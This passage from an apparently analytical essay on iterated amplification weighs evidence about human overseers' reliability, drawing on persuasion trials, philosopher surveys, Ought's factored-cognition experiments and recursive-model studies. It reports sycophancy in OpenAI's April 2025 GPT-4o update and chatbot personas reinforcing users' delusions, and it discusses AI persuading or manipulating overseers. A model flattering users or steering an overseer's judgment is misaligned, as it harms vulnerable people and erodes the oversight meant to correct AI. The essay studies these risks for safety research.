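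Persuaders were not randomly assigned to tell the truth or lie, so these are correlations. They still look like a mild version of Dai's adversarial examples for reasoning, which are arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite some trials in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and others in which it talked people into them. If persuasion works about equally well in both directions, an overseer's change of mind after talking with an AI is poor evidence that she has learned something.

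The trials provide less evidence about philosophical arguments. The persuaders in the opinion studies mostly persuaded people with facts, and the argument that nothing can harm the dead contains hardly any. It may be less persuasive than many statistics, or more persuasive because Hana has nothing to check it against.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised gifts by about 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

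The fading of persuasive effects should reassure a person who can wait a year before deciding. It is much less reassuring for iterated amplification, because a copy of Hana answers within minutes of reading a message, when the effect is strongest. Developers then train the next model on that answer, even though the real Hana may later return to her old opinion.

Nobody had prepared the participants for persuasion, whereas an overseer could learn to expect it and to check claims before accepting them. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the persuaders but not their audience, so their trials don't show how much such training would help. A warning alone may not be enough, since earlier research they cite found that labeling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect. On the other hand, the AIs in these trials were following instructions to inform people, not searching through thousands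 of messages for one that would make a particular person betray her colleagues.

### From the laboratory to the button

Dai suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations. The boxcar cases should be inside that range for philosophers, who have discussed them for decades, yet their verdicts still depended on the order in which the cases were presented. This counts against the assumption that an overseer is reliable on familiar questions and needs protection only from strange ones. But rating an act 4.2 instead of 3.2 isn't a catastrophe, and people with unsteady opinions about boxcars can still consistently refuse to harm anyone in practice.

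The power experiments are much harder to extrapolate. Tripling the number of followers raised the share of leaders who enriched themselves from 39 to 61 percent. zhukeepa's imaginary button multiplies a person's power by a quadrillion, which is about 31 triplings. If each tripling added 22 points, the share would pass 100 percent on the third. The experiment therefore shows at best the direction of the effect, and possibly not even that. Bendahan and colleagues think that corruption at small stakes shows how strong the effect of power is, but that follows only if temptation grows faster than conscience as the stakes rise. A student who takes a few dollars from a classmate may see it as a game and might never take a family's food. Someone who already controls everything also has little reason to steal, although she may have many other reasons to do harm.

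Value drift over years is even further from what these researchers measured. The Swiss leaders made 15 decisions in a single session, and the longest follow-up in the persuasion trials lasted 10 months. The closest evidence on years of thought comes from philosophers, whose verdicts on the boxcar case were no steadier than those of non-philosophers. That comparison isn't an experiment, because people choose to become philosophers. A career also leaves little time for any one question. An idealized human with a thousand years for a single problem might do better, or might reach firm conclusions that depend on which considerations came up first.

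Short experiments are also bad at catching rare failures, the kind Christiano worried about when he imagined feeling an urge to destroy everything on one day in a million. If none of the 18,978 conversations in the persuasion trials had produced anything alarming, and each counted as an independent test, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the 349,525 fifteen-minute sessions that A[10] stands in for would contain about 55 failures.

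## Surveys, history and reports from chatbot users

Christiano's claim that people will converge on good enough answers is about much longer periods of thought than laboratory sessions, which last minutes or hours. Professional philosophy is probably the closest thing to a test of that claim, because trained people have spent centuries on some of the questions that a tree of copies would have to answer.

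### What philosophers think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of 1,785 philosophers from late 2020. Among theories of how to act, 37 percent favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 percent favored deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 percent favored consequentialism, which looks only at results. Some chose more than one theory. About 48 percent thought it permissible to eat meat, and 45 percent thought people should be vegetarian or vegan. The most popular answer to any of the 40 questions put to every respondent, at 80 percent, was that there is an external world that people can know about.

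Other answers are relevant to proposals for amplification. About 61 percent of respondents thought that fish are conscious, 32 percent thought that flies are, and 37 percent thought that future AI systems will be, so philosophers would probably disagree about whether the creatures in Dai's computer game are conscious. About 49 percent thought that a person who uploaded her mind to a computer would die, and 25 percent thought she would survive, so anyone who plans to upload wise people and defer to them is asking those people to risk death.

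Only 23 percent of the invited philosophers completed the survey. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to take part. Bourget and Chalmers recalculated the results with weights for gender and specialization, and few figures moved by more than three points, but they couldn't correct for differences they had no data on. Their questions also came from English-language, mostly analytic philosophy, so the disagreement might be wider among the world's philosophers. On the other hand, people choose questions for such surveys because experts disagree about them, and nearly all experts would agree that torturing children for fun is wrong.

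The survey also found an order effect like those in the boxcar experiments. Among philosophers who wouldn't push a man off a bridge to save five people, 84 percent would divert a trolley if they saw the trolley question first, and 67 percent if they saw the bridge question first. But when Bourget and Chalmers checked nine other pairs of related questions, they found no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. They concluded that an order effect as strong as the trolley one may be the exception. This is good news for an overseer, although the survey isn't a very sensitive test, because dozens of other questions may separate the two questions in a pair.

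Choosing specialists as overseers doesn't settle who is right. Among philosophers of religion who chose a side, 78 percent were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying religion may lead people to belief, or believers may be more likely to study religion, and the two effects can't be distinguished from the survey data. A developer who wanted the best-informed overseer on the existence of God would get a different answer from one who wanted a typical philosopher.

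### Eleven years later

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, so they could measure the "swing" in each view's support, meaning its change relative to the average support for all views on that question. If support for X rises from 50 to 55 percent and support for its only rival falls from 30 to 25 percent, the swing to X is five points. Across comparable departments, the largest swing was 7.5 points, on whether the standards for knowing something vary with context.

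Among people who answered the survey both times, most swings were under two points. The largest was 5.9 points toward not diverting the trolley, and consequentialism lost four points. Bourget and Chalmers thought this tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views.

A swing is a net figure, though. If 15 philosophers in 100 abandon consequentialism for deontology and another 15 do the reverse, the swing is zero even though 30 have changed their minds. The small swings are therefore stronger evidence against steady movement in one direction, which convergence requires, than against individuals changing their minds.

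Some of the change came from new respondents. Belief in a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, became more common across departments but slightly less common among the people who answered twice. Views that gained more ground through new respondents were often more popular with younger philosophers. This fits the suggestion, from the argument over zhukeepa's button, that progress comes as older thinkers die and younger ones replace them, but it fits changing fashion equally well. In any case, amplification has no such turnover built in, so developers would have to replace Hana deliberately.

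Eleven years is a short time, and philosophers spend much of it on teaching and committee work. Someone who thought about nothing but promises to the dead for ten thousand years might do much better. But one survey result is evidence of what philosophers would expect from such a person. About 60 percent favored permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally hold different opinions, and 17 percent rejected it. If permissivism is true of ethics, two people could both reason perfectly and never agree, and Hana's answer after ten thousand years could still differ from the one another perfect reasoner would reach.

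### Why the arguments don't settle anything

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers defends a version of the pessimistic view. He claims that philosophers as a group have converged less on true answers to their biggest questions than hard scientists have over the same period. On 23 of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey, the leading view had less than 60 percent support. There are no comparable surveys from 1809 or 1909, so he uses two famous lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

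Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise. Mathematicians start from axioms that hardly anyone rejects, and scientists start from observations. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backward to a premise and give it up with little difficulty. Arguments therefore lead to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side replaces the crude version of its view with a better one. Arguments work best at ruling views out. For example, most philosophers accept that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge.

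If he's right, a tree of copies should be good at part of the work. The copies could find and reject the crude version of the claim that nothing can harm the dead by showing that it also implies there is no reason to honor wills. A defender could then say that wills matter because the living need to trust that their own wills will be respected. Hana would have a better argument on each side and still have to decide. The copies would probably agree about which premise to deny because they share her temperament, and an outsider could easily mistake their agreement for convergence on the truth.

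Chalmers considers the objection that philosophy has made plenty of progress, but that fields such as physics leave philosophy once they start solving their problems. He answers that this explains why philosophers haven't converged, but doesn't show that they have. Maslen, in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, concludes that nobody can currently say whether it does. That seems too cautious about the big questions, on which philosophers have converged far less than mathematicians have on Hilbert's problems. It seems reasonable about progress in a wider sense, which for Chalmers includes better arguments, new methods and greater understanding. In the 2020 survey, 42 percent of philosophers thought that there had been a lot of progress, 47 percent a little and 4 percent none.

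Christiano's best reply may come from another of Chalmers's concessions. Disagreement among experts can prevent a community from knowing something, but Chalmers doesn't think it always prevents a single person from knowing it. So Hana could reach the right answer even if other people never accepted it. However, she would have no way to show this to the developers, who have to decide whether to train a model on her answers.

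*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophers have broken the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as scientists do, yet many philosophers doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical belief on an expert's word. The combination is odd because dividing up the questions makes sense if philosophers rely on each other's findings. Amplification raises the same problem, since the Hana at the top relies on copies whose reasoning she has no time to repeat. That is fine for bus fares, but if the doubters are right about testimony, a copy's verdict that promises lapse at death should carry little weight with her until she has thought the question through herself.

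### Slavery and the direction of moral change

Participants in the 2018 debate used slavery as their example of a mistake that the people making it couldn't see. The participant who raised it noted that societies gave up slavery only after a very long time and several armed conflicts. The dates support this. Aristotle argued in the fourth century BC that some people are slaves by nature. Around AD 380, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning human beings at all. Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833 and compensated the owners. The United States abolished it in 1865 after a civil war, and Mauritania in 1981.

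So a good argument was available for more than 1,400 years before a major power acted on it. Chalmers says philosophers may have come to agree on human equality, but he thinks this reflects a wider convergence in society. The enslaved people of what is now Haiti, who rose up in 1791 and won independence in 1804, probably did more for abolition than most professors of ethics. This suggests that moral progress partly depends on people who suffer from a mistake and can make others pay attention to it. In a tree of copies of a slaveholder from 1600, the copies could list objections to slavery, but none of them would have been enslaved or have any reason to revolt.

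We also can't tell from history which changes were improvements. Each generation judges earlier ones by its own standards, so the past will look like progress toward the present whatever actually happened. One partial test is whether the earlier people could have accepted the change by their own standards. Abolition does well on this test. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked Americans what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave, and his question had force because his audience already celebrated a declaration of equality.

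Lending at interest is harder to classify. The medieval church taught that it was a sin, and few Christians today think of their mortgage as a moral problem. Perhaps people learned that lending to a merchant differs from exploiting a starving neighbor, which would be an improvement by medieval standards. Or perhaps they stopped caring about the prohibition because it was inconvenient, which would be value drift. Probably both happened. A record of Hana's answers over many rounds of training would raise the same difficulty, because her answers could be identical whether a good argument or convenience had changed her mind.

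The historical record is also biased, because the winners of moral disputes write the textbooks and people rarely preserve the losing side's case. History gives fairly good evidence that whole societies can hold terrible views for centuries and eventually drop some of them, but much weaker evidence that they drop terrible views more reliably than good ones.

### Rulers

In May 1791, Maximilien Robespierre urged France's National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Three years later, he was the most prominent member of the committee that ran the Terror, in which thousands of people were guillotined. Power may have corrupted him, but France was also at war by then, his rivals were trying to destroy him, and someone with his certainty may always have been capable of such violence.

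Even a study of many rulers can't easily show whether power corrupts, because ruthless people are better at getting power. If one would-be ruler in ten is ruthless, and the ruthless are nine times as likely to succeed, half of all rulers will be ruthless even if power changes nobody. Hereditary monarchs allow a better comparison, since an eldest son inherits the throne whatever his character. But growing up in a palace is unusual and could itself affect character. Rebels also tend to remove weak kings as well as cruel ones, so long reigns belong disproportionately to kings who were good at keeping power. Chroniclers had patrons and enemies, which could bias their accounts. The Swiss experiments avoided these problems by assigning power at random, but they studied students and used small sums of money.

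American presidents kept to two terms until Franklin Roosevelt partly because other people stopped those who wanted more. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, and no law prevented a third until 1951. Ulysses Grant sought his party's nomination for a third term in 1880 and Theodore Roosevelt ran for one in 1912, but their party and the voters turned them down. zhukeepa's button removes the people who can refuse someone more power. Iterated amplification as Christiano describes it keeps some of them, since developers can stop training, but only while they still understand what they would be stopping.

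### A model that agreed too much

Evidence about the effects of unusual inputs on people has accumulated faster than evidence about the effects of power. Since 2025, hundreds of millions of people have talked regularly with chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots have disclosed some of the problems.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) identified that feedback as users' immediate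 "thumbs up" ratings.

OpenAI did not intend to make people angrier or more impulsive. Its developers rewarded what users liked in the moment, which included agreement. Dai feared that well-meaning AI would do something similar, finding a weak spot in people's judgment while searching for what they want. Hana's trainers also collect her on-the-spot judgments, but she would know that her answers were training a model, whereas a user tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is thinking about something else.

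The quick withdrawal is only somewhat encouraging, because the flattery was so crude that it annoyed people and they complained. A model that was slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months. OpenAI was also describing its own mistake, and had an interest in presenting it as brief and solved.

### Rates and what they count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) usefully gives its estimates as shares of active users. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly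 users, this comes to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

Those totals could be far too high. OpenAI warned that detecting rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If 1 user in 10,000 is in crisis, and the system catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, then among a million users it will flag 90 people in crisis and about 1,000 who aren't. OpenAI hasn't said how accurate its system is, so outsiders can't do the real calculation. The totals could also be too low, because people can be quite deluded without showing it in what they type.

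Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much harm the chatbot caused. In any group of 800 million people, some are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them will talk to a chatbot if one is available. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

OpenAI had mental health clinicians judge different models' replies to difficult conversations. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, they found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also chose the conversations because they were hard, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, the same troubled person would get noticeably different replies depending on the model. OpenAI published no figures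 on whether people then recovered faster or believed fewer false things.

### Cases

Clinicians see far fewer people but learn much more about each of them. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his team analyzed reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots. They found clear delusional beliefs, he told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*), but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a long-term illness such as schizophrenia. This is some evidence that not all of these people were in the early stages of an illness they would have had anyway. But the reports leave out people whose strange ideas faded before anyone wrote about them, and journalists prefer dramatic cases.

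Dohnány et al. propose that these delusions arise from the interaction between the chatbot and the user's vulnerability, rather than from either alone. A chatbot tends to go along with what a user says, and people tend to look for confirmation, so in a long exchange each reply strengthens the belief behind the user's next message. The user also grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from people who might disagree. This account explains how the cases could happen, but not how common they are.

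For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and described a recurring pattern. Someone starts talking with ChatGPT about consciousness or mysticism, often using a prompt copied from elsewhere, and comes to believe that a being has awakened in the chatbot. Its replies take on a stable character, or "persona", often featuring spirals and talk of recursion. The user begins posting the persona's manifestos, along with prompts that produce similar personas for other people. Eventually, the chatbot writes nearly everything the account posts. Lopez thought that full psychosis was the exception and that some cases were harmless, but that most reinforced false beliefs. LessWrong's page on human-AI safety now lists her post above Dai's posts from 2018.

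In the comments, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. If it were 40,000, that would be 1 in 20,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. She found these people because they posted, so her sample overrepresents the behavior she was describing. She can't say how many people had the same conversations and dismissed them.

Lopez's readers disagreed about the word "parasitic". One pointed out that users who believe a persona is conscious may think they are helping someone in need, which would make them misguided altruists. Another compared a language model to a curved mirror that enlarges an impulse the human brings to it. Lopez replied that she used the word only where the user was harmed, and that a persona can harm someone who acts from kindness. She had tried to write that most cases weren't harmful but found she couldn't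 honestly say so. Her readers' account and hers are compatible on the main point, since a model that amplifies a user's own bad idea can still do damage.

### What the user brought and what the chatbot added

Lopez noticed that the people most affected seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people already interested in mysticism. She gave no rates for these groups, and Reddit users who post about awakened beings may well mention such things more often than others. Still, prior vulnerability almost certainly explains part of what she saw.

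The timing of these cases is the best evidence that the chatbot contributed to them. Lopez found almost none that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a sudden jump at the start of April. The number of people with a brain injury or an interest in the occult didn't jump that month, but OpenAI's products did change that spring, and she mainly suspected an update of 27 March. The flattering update came too late to have started the rise. She also traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, but ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals, so it would account for the most cases even if all chatbots were equally risky. People were also sharing the prompts and news stories about them, and either could produce a sharp rise without any change in the model.

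A chat log can show who introduced an idea, which a weekly rate or a Reddit post can't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by a group at Stanford, uses this kind of evidence. If a user writes on Monday that he may be a prophet and the chatbot agrees on Tuesday, the chatbot has reinforced his idea, which is quite different from raising it first. But people who donate their logs after a crisis aren't typical users, so such logs are better for studying how a spiral develops than how often spirals occur.

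One first-person account in the comments on Lopez's post is especially relevant to an overseer. The writer had heard about personas and wanted to study them, then fell into the state he was studying, which lasted from April to late June. He described grandiose delusions, little appetite, and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to his brain. He had been short of sleep because of work, but reported taking nothing stronger than aspirin, vitamins and an occasional drink. He thought he had discovered a new kind of trance. Another reader told him that he had textbook symptoms of mania, including the belief that his condition was unlike anything in history, and that he should see a psychologist.

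This is one unverified comment, and the commenter may already have been prone to mania. But he approached the chatbot as an investigator, knew roughly what to expect, and even afterward couldn't assess what had happened to him as well as a stranger could. An overseer would likewise need colleagues who could assess what was happening to her, and copies of her who had read the same messages might not be able to.

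These rates can't be applied directly to a tree of copies, because a rate of 0.07 percent across hundreds of millions of users combines a few people at serious risk with many more at almost none. If Hana is in the larger group, hundreds of thousands of sessions may pass without trouble, but if she is in the smaller one, the same conversation could affect every copy of her that has it. Screening an overseer for the risks on Lopez's list would take little effort and probably be worthwhile. It would not have helped with the flattering update, which went out to people in general.

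## Tests of divided reasoning and of models that imitate people

Screening might find an overseer who stays steady in every session, but it can't show whether many short sessions add up to good reasoning. Yudkowsky and Christiano had no data on that question in 2018, and Christiano proposed testing it by experiment. Ought ran several such experiments before the end of 2019, with people in every role. It called the subject factored cognition, which its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described as the question of whether, and how, people can break complex thinking into fairly small pieces that each still make sense. Stuhlmüller noted that even a positive answer wouldn't align an AI without the other parts of a plan such as iterated amplification.

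### Ten minutes at a time

In the autumn of 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require both an insight and a working program. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

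That averages 72 minutes per puzzle, long enough for one person to have solved many of them. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug remained to the end, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

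This fits the 2018 comment about scientists who have ten minutes each and no time to learn what the others found. But it is weak evidence, because the players were new to the format and Ought spread them over so many puzzles that 15 of the 40 never got more than five players. A relay also runs in a line, where the 41st player inherits everybody's notes, rather than in a tree, where a copy of Hana sees one small question.

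### An honest expert and a liar

In 2019 Ought turned to trees of sub-questions, in which each participant saw only one sub-question. At first participants used the trees to produce answers to questions such as "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" Ought found that any interesting task needed an enormous tree, and in March 2019 it switched to comparing answers, such as whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the noun question.

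Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gave further reasons for the switch. When experts or machines can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their skill from small pieces. Training a model also requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, which comparisons provide. And checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. A few months earlier, Dai had questioned whether this is true of philosophy.

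In Ought's main game, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong answer, but neither could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a smaller game, in which a different judge had to pick the honest reply in the same way. This continued until a judge chose without asking anything.

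Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that the method works reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were specific to the game's rules or to music reviews. One judge's careless mistake could let the liar win, so Ought began looking into giving the same question to several people and letting them vote, a simple form of reliability amplification. The trees also kept growing, and one was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. Ought then had the two experts agree on one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

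The shortcut of following one path through an argument works if the disagreement depends on a single point. Disputes about a music review usually do, because somebody has misread a sentence. Chalmers's account of philosophical argument suggests that a defender who loses on one premise can often retreat to another, so winning on one path may settle very little.

### Forty-nine film reviews

Ought (2020) then reported a simpler test. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with sub-claims, and the sub-claims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined them. People who hadn't read the review each judged one step, such as how likely a sub-claim was, given its quotations. A claim passed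 only if every step looked sound. Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of which were true.

People who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. When judges saw the claim with quotations, the method classified 65 percent of the claims correctly. When the experts added a layer of sub-claims, it classified 69 percent correctly, a gain of about two claims in this small sample. With the sub-claims, the method accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

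Even these figures are inflated, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. The best setting for the two-layer trees took nearly the lowest estimate anyone gave for each step and accepted the step if that estimate was above 23 percent. When Ought used the middle estimate and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Bare claims also reached 55 percent with the best setting Ought found for them. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed a lot about the same step.

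One of the errors involved a false claim that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters kids and brats, which made the claim look likely. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were older, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation to refute the claim.

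Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. All four sub-claims seemed relevant, but none showed that he was glad about the politics. He was instead excited about the film's artistic view of history. Judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and they made this mistake on eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting.

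True claims failed for a related reason. One review described scene after scene in which a decent woman put up with rude and hostile people. The passage as a whole was favorable to the film, but no single sentence was, so no quotation could show that it was favorable.

Philosophical arguments often go wrong because they leave something out. The argument that Hana's promise has lapsed leaves out wills, and a judge who sees only one step is unlikely to notice. Hana's sense of owing her mother the visits may also resemble the favorable passage, since no single fact accounts for it.

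Ought believed that longer arguments, better instructions and rebuttals written in the second expert's own words would help. It hadn't tried these changes when it published, so the experiment shows at most that a crude version of the method catches some bad arguments.

### From paid participants to software

This was the last experiment of its kind that Ought reported. In the only comment under Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for plans that rely on divided reasoning.

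Ought's next project was Elicit, a tool for making forecasts, which it introduced in *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020). Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant and wrote that "human work is too expensive" for that. It still listed factored cognition among "yet unproven approaches". Stuhlmüller later called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments, because language models could by then do the small tasks. For a question about the scientific literature, Elicit would find relevant papers, answer the question from each abstract and combine the answers.

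*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved such programs by having a person look for the component that fails, then split it further or give it more context. The human trials ended without success or refutation. They could hardly have refuted anything, because the largest tree Ought described had 195 assignments, while a tenth-round model stands in for hundreds of thousands.

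Stuhlmüller also admitted "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his early presentation of the idea. His examples showed people splitting up ordinary estimates. For problems far beyond the overseer, the people in the tree would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he thought harder to get right. This difficulty matters for philosophy, where much of the work is working out which concepts to use.

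### Models in the tree

EleutherAI, a research group, ran an early test of the language model GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. Working through the brackets one step at a time, the model got 66 percent of problems right with one level of nesting, 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. When it had to answer at once, it got about 15, 4 and 2 percent right. The advantage of working in steps grew from about four times to about eleven times, but the model still got most of the deepest problems wrong because every step had to be right.

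Newer systems let the model decide how to split the work. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which a model examines a long task, writes code to break it up and calls further models to handle the pieces. The models often recovered from a bad first split, but that split still affected how well they did, and showing them worked examples improved the split. Adding layers didn't reliably help. Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with more layers because it often made syntax errors and the calls below it made more of them.

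*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which tried to reproduce those results with other models, reported lower accuracy and long delays when lower-level calls could split their work again. In one test, the system had to find information hidden in a long text. Some lower-level calls produced the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, which the model knew from training, instead of searching the text. These numbers are the particle counts at which atomic nuclei are especially stable. In another case, a model wrote long step-by-step essays and kept starting new calls to check answers it already had.

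Stronger models have appeared since, and syntax errors are probably becoming rarer. The magic numbers are more worrying, because a model that lost track of its source substituted something familiar. A copy that knows only that person A promised person B to do something might fall back on textbook positions about promises in the same way. Wrong numbers in a search task are easy to spot, but a textbook answer about promises would seem reasonable even if it had nothing to do with Hana's mother.

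*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) traces errors to splitting the problem, solving the smallest pieces and merging the results. On a task that involved joining letters taken from a list, the system sometimes recovered from a mistake in the pieces when the model at the top ignored the split and solved the whole problem directly. That is sensible for a short list, but developers want amplification for questions that the person at the top can't answer alone, where this kind of recovery isn't available.

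*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for deep trees. It proves that a tree with a fixed number of layers can't do anything a single model couldn't, but that one with no limit on its layers has exponentially more computing power. This result is about what such systems can compute in principle, and in the trials above, models stumbled at the second layer. The paper also points out that errors can be contained if the system discards a model's working after each sub-task and passes on only the answer, so that a mistake in the working can't mislead the other calls.

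This trade is good for arithmetic but bad for the promise, because Hana needs the reasons as well as the verdict, and the system has discarded them. If it keeps them, she has more to read in her fifteen minutes and more that could mislead her.

Each of these experiments used questions with known answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still treats it as an open question which tasks people can usefully divide, and warns that sub-tasks fail when they lose context. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on contested questions. A partial one would be easy to run. Researchers could give the boxcar cases to a tree of models in both orders, and check whether the tree's verdicts depend on the order more or less than a single model's do. More dependence would be a bad sign, though less wouldn't show that the tree's verdicts were right.

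### A "pretty huge ask"

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that an imitation of a human would have to preserve the person's intelligence and goodness, and remain good inside a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. He called this "a pretty huge ask". After GPT-3 appeared, Christiano argued that progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's view look much worse than it did in 2018. He expected inexact imitations of humans that do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many worked together, though he said this wasn't clear.

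An opponent replied that it didn't look much worse to him yet. He argued that a weak system's good behavior on many tests doesn't show how a stronger successor will behave. For example, the apes from which humans evolved reliably had children, but many of their descendants use contraception. He also still doubted that difficult thinking could be split among harmless parts. Someone else pointed to the gap between what people think they should do and what they do. A model that imitates human writing well will condemn lying and also lie, and will take all sides of moral disputes.

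Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether imperfect imitations of people would be smart. Models that fall well short of exact imitation write, program and discuss ethics competently. Whether such models are good is harder to judge, because their answers only show what they have learned to say, and the question about the bureaucracy has barely been tested. Developers train today's chatbots first on text by millions of people and then on human ratings, so a tree of them would not be built on the judgment of one particular person like Hana.

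Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the two researchers behind the boxcar experiments, worked with two others to train a version of GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then put ten philosophical questions to the model and to Dennett. For each question, participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of five. Twenty-five experts on his work picked correctly 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Ordinary people did little better than guessing.

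A model that is now old could often fool specialists with a single answer. That is impressive, but the model is the kind of copy Yudkowsky didn't trust, one that merely passes for the original.

### Copied and exaggerated biases

Some biases are stronger in language models than in people, so a tree of models may be more biased than a tree of people. The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put moral dilemmas to a sample of Americans and to several language models. People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, and the models did so more strongly. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so their advice could flip when the wording changed from doing something to refraining from it. The psychologists suspected that these biases came from the training that turns a model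 into a chatbot.

Developers could partly cancel the habit of saying "no" by asking every question both ways. The preference for doing nothing would remain, since rewording the question doesn't change which option is inaction. In the household question, that preference would favor keeping the car, which may be harmless, but in a pandemic it could lead to many deaths.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's moral answers. When researchers asked GPT-4o whether an act in a trolley problem was morally permissible, rather than whether "I" should do it, 99 percent of its answers were utilitarian, favoring whatever saved the most lives. Models built to reason at length gave utilitarian answers more often than other models, but they also often refused to answer. The researchers concluded that results from a single prompt are unreliable. This suggests that some of the moral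 views reported for models depend more on the prompt than on the model.

Models can also agree with people for different reasons. Another group collected the stories from 24 cognitive science papers and compared models' judgments about cause and blame with those of human participants. Newer models agreed with people more closely overall but weighed the factors in the stories quite differently than people did. They may therefore disagree with people in new cases where those factors favor different judgments, and many of the strange cases that worry Dai are of this kind.

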